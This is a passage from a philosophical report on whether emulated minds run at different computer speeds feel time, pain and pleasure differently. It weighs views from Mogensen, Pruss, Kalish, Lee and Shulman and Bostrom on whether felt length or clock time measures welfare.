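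Counting frames would still not yield step-indexed time. Suppose the frames follow the alpha rhythm. Ten simulated seconds would contain 80 frames when the rhythm was at its slowest and 120 at its fastest, and the second stretch would feel one and a half times as long. On the step-indexed view, the two stretches should seem equally long because they contain the same amount of simulated time. Frame counting makes clock speed irrelevant, but it makes felt duration depend on the number of frames rather than the amount of simulated time.

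It is also unclear how the number of frames affects how long an experience feels. Merino-Rajme thinks that people form a rough impression of how many quanta have gone by. Mogensen points out that experience does not seem to be divided into pieces, and suggests that the number of frames could matter even if nobody is aware of it. Lee's argument about density, applied here, raises a problem for both options. If the brain counts the frames, the feeling of length seems to depend on the result of the count, which one momentary or atomic experience could present. If nothing counts them, a person with 2,000 frames of headache has had more experiences than someone with 667, but we have no explanation of why her headache should feel longer.

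### Mirroring in phenomenal time

Defenders of the extensional model have a different repair available, because they need not measure the parts of an experience by the clock. Lee describes a version in which the parts of an experience have a place in phenomenal time as well as clock time. Hearing a melody could then take two milliseconds of clock time and two seconds of phenomenal time. He notes that even the order of the parts could differ between clock time and phenomenal time.

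This version gives a long headache a length more easily than the atomic view does. On Foster and Dainton's overlap theory, neighbouring experiences share parts, so one can add up a headache without counting any of it twice, even if every moment feels the same. Adding atoms produced 25 minutes for run A because atoms have no parts in common, even when they overlap in time or in what they present.

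The extensional theorist can restate the mirroring principle in these terms. Let p(A) be the phenomenal duration of the experience of A, and let D(A) again be its presented duration. Duration mirroring becomes:

p(A) = D(A)

Whether this formula is informative depends on what p(A) means. The following argument is original. If the phenomenal duration of a hearing is just how long the note seems in it, then the formula is true by definition. Nothing that happens in the computer could make it false, even if the hearing runs fast, stops for an hour or takes place backwards.

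Suppose instead that phenomenal time is a feature of the stream as a whole. The formula then implies that if an oddball picture seems 12 per cent longer than its neighbours, the experience of it should take up 12 per cent more phenomenal time, and so should everything the person hears or sees along with it. Lee thinks the flicker findings contradict this prediction. A better experiment could confirm or refute it.

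A defender could avoid refutation by giving each sense its own phenomenal time. Lee compares this to replacing one sheet of rubber with a fabric of interwoven pieces that stretch separately, and asks how many pieces there would have to be. Dividing the stream by sense would not be enough for the flickering picture, since people see both its length and its flicker, and each would need its own phenomenal time. If a defender adds a phenomenal time only because some presented duration fails to fit the rest, the formula becomes true by definition again.

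The formula also doesn't cover a long headache. No single experience presents fifteen minutes, so the phenomenal duration of the headache in B has no presented duration to match. The extensional theorist gets that phenomenal duration by adding up those of the parts, and the formula does not specify what the parts' durations depend on. One could believe in phenomenal time and think that it always matches clock time, in which case the headache in C would be a third as long as the one in B.

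John Stuart Mill, like Carnap, thought that time was a special case. According to Phillips, Michael Pelczar replies that phenomenal duration no more requires objective duration than phenomenal shape requires objective shape. If Pelczar is right, the computer could produce two phenomenal seconds in two milliseconds or in 33 minutes. But this only removes a constraint on phenomenal time. It doesn't establish that phenomenal time follows simulated time.

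### Step-indexed time with and without the principle

Most people who accept step-indexed time will have to give up duration mirroring, ratio mirroring or both, though they can keep order mirroring.

But step-indexed time does not strictly require denying the principle, since the principle is never false on Chuard's static snapshot view. On that view, a listener who judges that two notes were equally long relies on memory and belief, and the computer can produce the same memories and beliefs at any speed. A static snapshot theorist can therefore accept both the principle and step-indexed time, if "how long it seems" refers to these judgements. An extensional theorist can also keep a form of the principle by stating it in phenomenal time, though Phillips would not regard that as his principle, because his claim concerns ordinary time.

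Denying the principle is not sufficient for step-indexed time either. Suppose an engineer connects the counter in the listener's simulated brain to the computer's clock, so that it adds one for every millisecond of clock time. If the count determines how long a note seems, a note that fills two seconds of simulated time seems two seconds long at r = 1 and two milliseconds long at r = 1,000. Suppose also that the listener's experience of the note is an atom that takes a tenth of a second of simulated time. At r = 1,000 the atom lasts a tenth of a millisecond and presents a note of two milliseconds. The mirroring principle is false of this experience, but the note's apparent length still depends on clock time.

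Sameness does not rule out this case, because the counter receives a different input at each speed, so the computation differs. In a sealed run, where nothing comes in from outside, sameness implies that the headaches in B and C seem equally long. It does not imply that either seems longer than the headache in A, because the computation in A is different. Someone could deny mirroring, accept sameness and agree with Lee that a fifteen-minute headache feels no longer than a five-minute one.

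## How much pain or pleasure a fast run contains

Even if fifteen simulated minutes of headache seem equally long to an emulation at every speed, the headache might be worse for her in a slow run, where it takes up more clock time. Writers on digital minds often assume that it would not be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. If such a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they say, subjective years seem the right measure of what it gains from a longer life. They list speed among nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources.

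The price of speed makes clear what depends on this assumption. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice as much hardware, up to speeds well above the human one. Suppose the cost is exactly proportional. The hardware that runs one emulation at r = 1,000 for a year could then run 1,000 emulations at normal speed for the same year. If simulated time is the measure of welfare, both uses of the hardware produce 1,000 years of it. If clock time is the measure, the slower emulations have 1,000 years of experience between them and the fast one has a single year. (This comparison is original.)

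In a passage that Tomasik (2011) quotes in *Sentience and clock speed*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky ask how to measure a prison sentence for an emulation. At r = 1,000, a four-year sentence could mean four years of clock time, which contain 4,000 years of simulated time, or four years of simulated time, which would be over in about a day and a half.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They asked what share of digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common answer was zero. We can infer little about speed from this, since more intense feelings or more hardware could also give a mind this capacity. Participants mentioned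 faster hardware as a possible source of greater capacity, but also that speed might add nothing if welfare depends on clock time.

### Whether Simone's lives are equally good

The usual argument for subjective time is that running the same program at another speed should not change how much pleasure or pain it contains. Tomasik says that if a "happiness algorithm" takes 20 steps, those steps matter just as much however quickly a computer runs them. In the same discussion, Pablo Stafforini says a faster run contains the same amount of pain packed into less time. As with apparent length, neither claim requires measuring pleasure or pain by the number of steps.

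Mogensen examines the argument through Simone, whose recorded life people re-run in under an hour or over decades. He separates two claims:

- Every run contributes equally to the part of her lifetime welfare that depends only on what her experiences are like.
- The best explanation of this equality is that felt duration, not clock time, determines how much good or harm a pleasure or pain does.

He accepts that the second claim would be plausible if the first were true, and attacks the first.

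One defence of the first claim is that Simone could not tell the runs apart, and experiences a subject cannot tell apart are equally good or bad for her. Mogensen replies with two constant pains, one lasting a second and the other two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t matches each moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, so the same reasoning would make them equally bad. The multiplier is arbitrary, so with f(t) = 604,800t a week of constant pain would be no worse than a second of it.

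A commenter on Mogensen's post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* objected that one can also pair the numbers from 0 to 1 with those from 0 to 2, even though the two ranges differ. Mogensen replied that his test also requires the subject to be unable to tell the paired moments apart. The pains meet this requirement, so the objection doesn't rescue the idea that indistinguishable pains are equally bad.

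Matching moments by stage of the computation would rule out such pairings, but Mogensen thinks this choice assumes what it is meant to prove. His example doesn't support clock time either, because a one-second and a two-second pain processed at the same speed differ in both processing and clock time. The dispute is over pains that differ in clock time but not in processing.

The other defence of the first claim is that every run performs the same computation. Mogensen replies with his objection to Turing machine models, that a model without time is incomplete. He mentions the mirroring principle as a view on which the timing of an experience helps determine what it represents, but he calls the principle controversial and does not rely on it.

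The argument can also be made without computers, using two brains that go through the same physical events, except that in one of them signals travel twice as fast and neurons wait half as long between firings. Many people would find it odd if the slower brain contained twice as much pain. Because this version involves no abstract model of computation, a critic cannot object that the model leaves out time. But concluding that the pains are equal because the events are the same ignores speed, the only respect in which the brains differ. The case relies on an intuition that speed doesn't matter and gives no independent reason to trust it.

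### Slowed pleasures

The intuition about speed conflicts with others that are just as natural. Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, shows this with three people who come into existence at one o'clock:

| Person | Experience | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | One hour of constant pleasure | 1 hour |
| Bob | Alice's hour of pleasure, then the same again | 2 hours |
| Chuck | Everything Bob experiences, at twice the speed | 1 hour |

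He then states four principles about the value of pleasure:

1. Lives with the same internal stream of experience are equally pleasant, whatever their speed.
2. Lives that fill the same period of clock time, with the same pleasure at each moment, are equally pleasant.
3. If one life is as pleasant as a second, and the second as pleasant as a third, then the first is as pleasant as the third.
4. Having the same pleasant experience twice is better than having it once.

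By principle 1, Chuck's life is as pleasant as Bob's. By principle 2, it is as pleasant as Alice's, since he and Alice feel the same constant pleasure throughout the same hour. By principle 3, Alice's life is as pleasant as Bob's, which contradicts principle 4.

Someone who believes in step-indexed time would reject principle 2, and Mogensen would reject principle 1. Lee, who thinks that a longer constant pain feels no different in itself, would have to reject principle 4 for constant pleasures. A commenter on Pruss's post suggested that people judge their own lives by their internal clocks and so ignore principle 2, while outside observers rely on it because they cannot see those clocks.

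Pruss keeps all four principles and concludes that constant, continuous pleasure is impossible. He suggests that pleasure comes in a finite number of pieces, so Chuck could have twice as many pieces as Alice. This works if the pieces are instantaneous and the moments of pleasure differ between the two lives. If the pieces last for a while and follow one another without gaps, Alice and Chuck still feel the same pleasure at every moment, and the contradiction returns.

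Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, considers a related case in which a video game and the player's brain both run at half speed. The player seems to get the same total pleasure over twice the time. But someone who enjoys a constant pleasure for ten minutes also seems to get twice as much as someone who enjoys the same pleasure for five. Pruss points out that dividing physical time into indivisible moments makes the puzzle worse, because the slowed game contains twice as many moments.

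He considers an internal clock in the brain, with pleasure occurring only when it ticks. A brain running at half speed has the same number of ticks, but each takes twice as long, so the total time spent in pleasure still doubles. He avoids this result by denying that anyone feels pleasure at an instant. On his view, a pleasure consists of a whole transition of the clock together with some other brain state, and each transition counts once, however long it takes.

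Pruss's proposal implies that a fast run and a slow run of the same episode are equally pleasant, because the simulated clock in an emulation would make the same number of transitions at every r. A drawback is that the proposal allows no momentary pleasures, which rules out theories such as Time-Slice Internalism, on which a person's basic experiences belong to instants. It also gives no measure of pleasure for a mind without such a clock.

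### How much worse faster frames could make a pain

Frames of experience raise a similar difficulty. Mogensen asks why the number of frames in a pain should matter, and he considers two answers.

A mind with faster frames feels changes in pain that a slower mind would average out. Some philosophers think that the badness of pain rises more than in proportion to its intensity. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity. Two successive moments of pain at intensities 8 and 2 have a total badness of 64 + 4 = 68. A mind that blurred them into two moments at intensity 5 would have a total of only 50. But this gives no reason to think that faster frames make a *constant* pain worse, since a constant pain has no changes to blur.

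The second answer is that experience might flicker on and off, with brief bursts of pain separated by gaps of unconsciousness too short to notice. If faster frames shrink the gaps and leave the bursts the same length, then pain fills more of the time. With bursts of x milliseconds and gaps of y milliseconds, pain fills a fraction x / (x + y) of the period, and the most it can fill is all of it. Speed can therefore make the pain worse by a factor of at most:

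(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

Suppose each burst lasts 30 milliseconds and each gap 70. A minute contains 600 bursts, which add up to 18 seconds of pain. However fast the frames become, the minute cannot contain more than 60 seconds of pain, so speed can multiply the pain by at most 60/18, or about 3.3. For speed to make a pain a million times worse, the bursts would have to fill only a millionth of ordinary waking life. Mogensen knows of no evidence that the bursts would keep their length as the frames sped up. He adds that this account in effect measures pain by clock time, because the faster pain is worse only by filling more of it.

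Michael St. Jules, in the comments on Mogensen's post, pointed out that the limit disappears if the bursts are instantaneous. Their lengths would all be zero, so we would have to count the bursts instead of adding up their lengths, and twice as many bursts would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen agreed that it seems wrong to count an experience as nothing because it has no length.

Another commenter pointed out that changing a processor's clock speed only changes the delay between operations, and suggested that the delay might matter as little as a period of unconsciousness. If so, even someone who measures pain by clock time could agree that some of Simone's runs are equally bad. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that flickering experience might undermine his assumption that her experiences take different amounts of clock time.

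As an original application of his formula, take the computer that needs 0.1 milliseconds to calculate each step and, at r = 0.001, waits 99.9 milliseconds before the next. If experience occurs only during the calculation, speeding up the computer can multiply the pain in an hour of clock time by at most 1 + 99.9/0.1 = 1,000. Removing the waiting would raise the speed to r = 1 and reach that limit. Going beyond r = 1 would require a chip that calculates each step more quickly. Each burst of experience would then be shorter, so the extra speed would add no pain per hour of clock time.

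### The same pain at two speeds

Suppose an emulation is in constant pain for ten simulated minutes. The run takes ten minutes of clock time at r = 1 and 0.6 seconds at r = 1,000. The implications of each mirroring claim for the fast run are original to this report, and they depend on the assumption that an experience lasts as long as the computation that realises it.

| Claim | How long the pain feels at r = 1,000, compared with r = 1 | How bad it is, if felt length counts |
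|---|---|---|
| Duration mirroring, if experience presents absolute durations | A thousandth as long | A thousandth as bad |
| Ratio mirroring | No comparison | Not settled |
| Simultaneity and order mirroring | No comparison | Not settled |
| Mirroring in phenomenal time, with sameness | Equally long | Equally bad |

If duration mirroring is true, each half-second of simulated pain takes half a millisecond, so it can present only half a millisecond of pain. Together, these short stretches feel 0.6 seconds long. Felt length and clock time then agree at every speed, so measuring welfare by either gives the same result. An hour of clock time contains an hour of felt pain whether the emulation runs at r = 1 or r = 1,000, so speed adds nothing to her capacity for welfare, contrary to Shulman and Bostrom.

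A defender of this position has to deny that the same computation produces the same experience at any speed. The argument from Simone then fails, because her runs do not contain the same experiences. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that they do, so duration mirroring would give him a stronger objection than any he uses. But on this view the emulation would sincerely say her pain had lasted ten minutes and be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Phillips avoids this problem by denying that experience presents absolute durations, but then duration mirroring has no consequences for the comparison between the runs.

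Ratio mirroring applies to events within one stream of experience, so two runs can each satisfy it with a different constant, just as two maps can each be accurate at a different scale. Comparing the runs requires the further assumption that the constant is the same for every mind. Pain in the fast run would then feel a thousandth as long as pain in the slow run, as it does under duration mirroring.

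Suppose that, within a single run, the computer runs the first five simulated minutes at r = 1 and the next five at r = 1,000. The first half takes 300 seconds and the second takes 0.3 seconds. If ratio mirroring applies to stretches this long, the first half feels 1,000 times as long as the second, although the emulation would report no difference. Phillips could resist this conclusion by limiting the principle to unified stretches of about half a second, but the principle would then imply almost nothing about long pains.

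Stated in phenomenal time, the principle gives Shulman and Bostrom the result they want only if sameness also holds. Under the principle, the phenomenal duration of each experience matches its presented duration, and by sameness both durations are equal across the two runs. If the phenomenal durations of successive experiences also add up, the fast pain feels ten minutes long, and an hour of clock time at r = 1,000 would contain about six weeks of felt pain. Someone could accept all of this and still think the fast pain is a thousandth as bad as the slow one, because it lasted only 0.6 seconds of clock time.

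### Whether felt length is what counts

Mogensen thinks we should not assume that felt length matters until we know what it is. On the cognitive account that Phillips and Arstila favour, a pain feels long when one's thoughts race relative to outside events. Mogensen finds it hard to see why racing thoughts in themselves should make a pain worse, although they might intensify it, for example by drawing attention to it.

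Devin Kalish replies in *The Subject in Subjective Time* that we get this intuition by imagining the wrong thoughts. Ordinary thoughts can race without the world seeming slow. The relevant thoughts are the ones that do the perceiving, and Kalish suggests that these are part of the subject to whom the pain happens. A subject who runs faster has more of herself present for each second of pain. Kalish expresses this by replacing the usual sum of welfare over time with another:

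∫ E(t) dt becomes ∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is the rate at which the subject's perceiving runs. For the constant pain, E stays the same and T′ equals r. The first formula gives 600E for the slow run and 0.6E for the fast one. The second gives 600 × E × 1 and 0.6 × E × 1,000, both of which equal 600E. The second formula is coherent, but it makes the runs equal only because Kalish multiplies by speed, so whether to accept that result depends on the reason for multiplying.

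Kalish notes that a brain running twice as fast processes the same amount of a hormone in half the time. Pain might work the same way, or it might be like the light in a room, where a lamp of constant brightness gives twice as much light in two hours as in one, however quickly the people in the room move. Mogensen reportedly objects that a person may be her feelings and not her thoughts, in which case thinking faster does not give her more of herself. Kalish admits that the proposal leaves problems unsolved, including static mental states that last for different lengths of time.

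The strongest support for subjective time may come from imagining the fast life from the inside. Kalish uses a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake in an arcade and learn that your whole life has been a game lasting a few minutes. If the machine ran your brain faster, so that you really went through every year of that life, most people would think it mattered far more than a few ordinary minutes of play, and more than a few minutes of play followed by false memories of decades. So people do not care only about how long the life seems afterwards. Yet no moment of the fast life is better or worse than the corresponding moment of a slow one, so we cannot tell from the intuition what makes the difference.

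Jason Schukraft, who studied subjective time in animals, saw no reason to treat the duration of an experience differently from its intensity. Two people can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and the pain matters rather than the strength of the shock. Mogensen replies that the strength of the shock is analogous to the shock's duration, and the intensity of the pain to the duration of the sensation. We can therefore care about how long the sensation lasts and still measure it by the clock.

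Some defenders of subjective time object that, according to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much clock time has passed. Mogensen answers that all observers agree about what an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer would read. For an emulation, this would be a clock beside the computer.

Speed would raise some kinds of welfare even if clock time is the right measure of pain. Kalish points out that a person who compresses her life has just as many achievements. If an emulation at r = 1,000 writes 50 good novels in a month, she has 50 achievements however we measure the length of her pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom's claim is therefore easier to defend for achievements than for pain, the case Mogensen discusses.

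Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10 to 30 per cent, where Schukraft had put it at 70. An original calculation shows that low confidence in subjective time does not by itself make a fast emulation's pain unimportant. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance that felt length determines how much a pain matters and an 80 per cent chance that clock time does. She also assumes that a pain at r = 1,000 has 1,000 times the felt length of a human pain of the same intensity and clock duration. If she takes an hour of human pain as her unit under both views, an hour of the emulation's pain counts on average as 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 201 human hours. If she takes the emulation's hour as her unit instead, a human hour counts as 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.8, so the emulation's hour counts as about 1.25 human hours.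 She needs a reason to choose one unit before she can use these probabilities to decide how much weight to give the emulation's pain.
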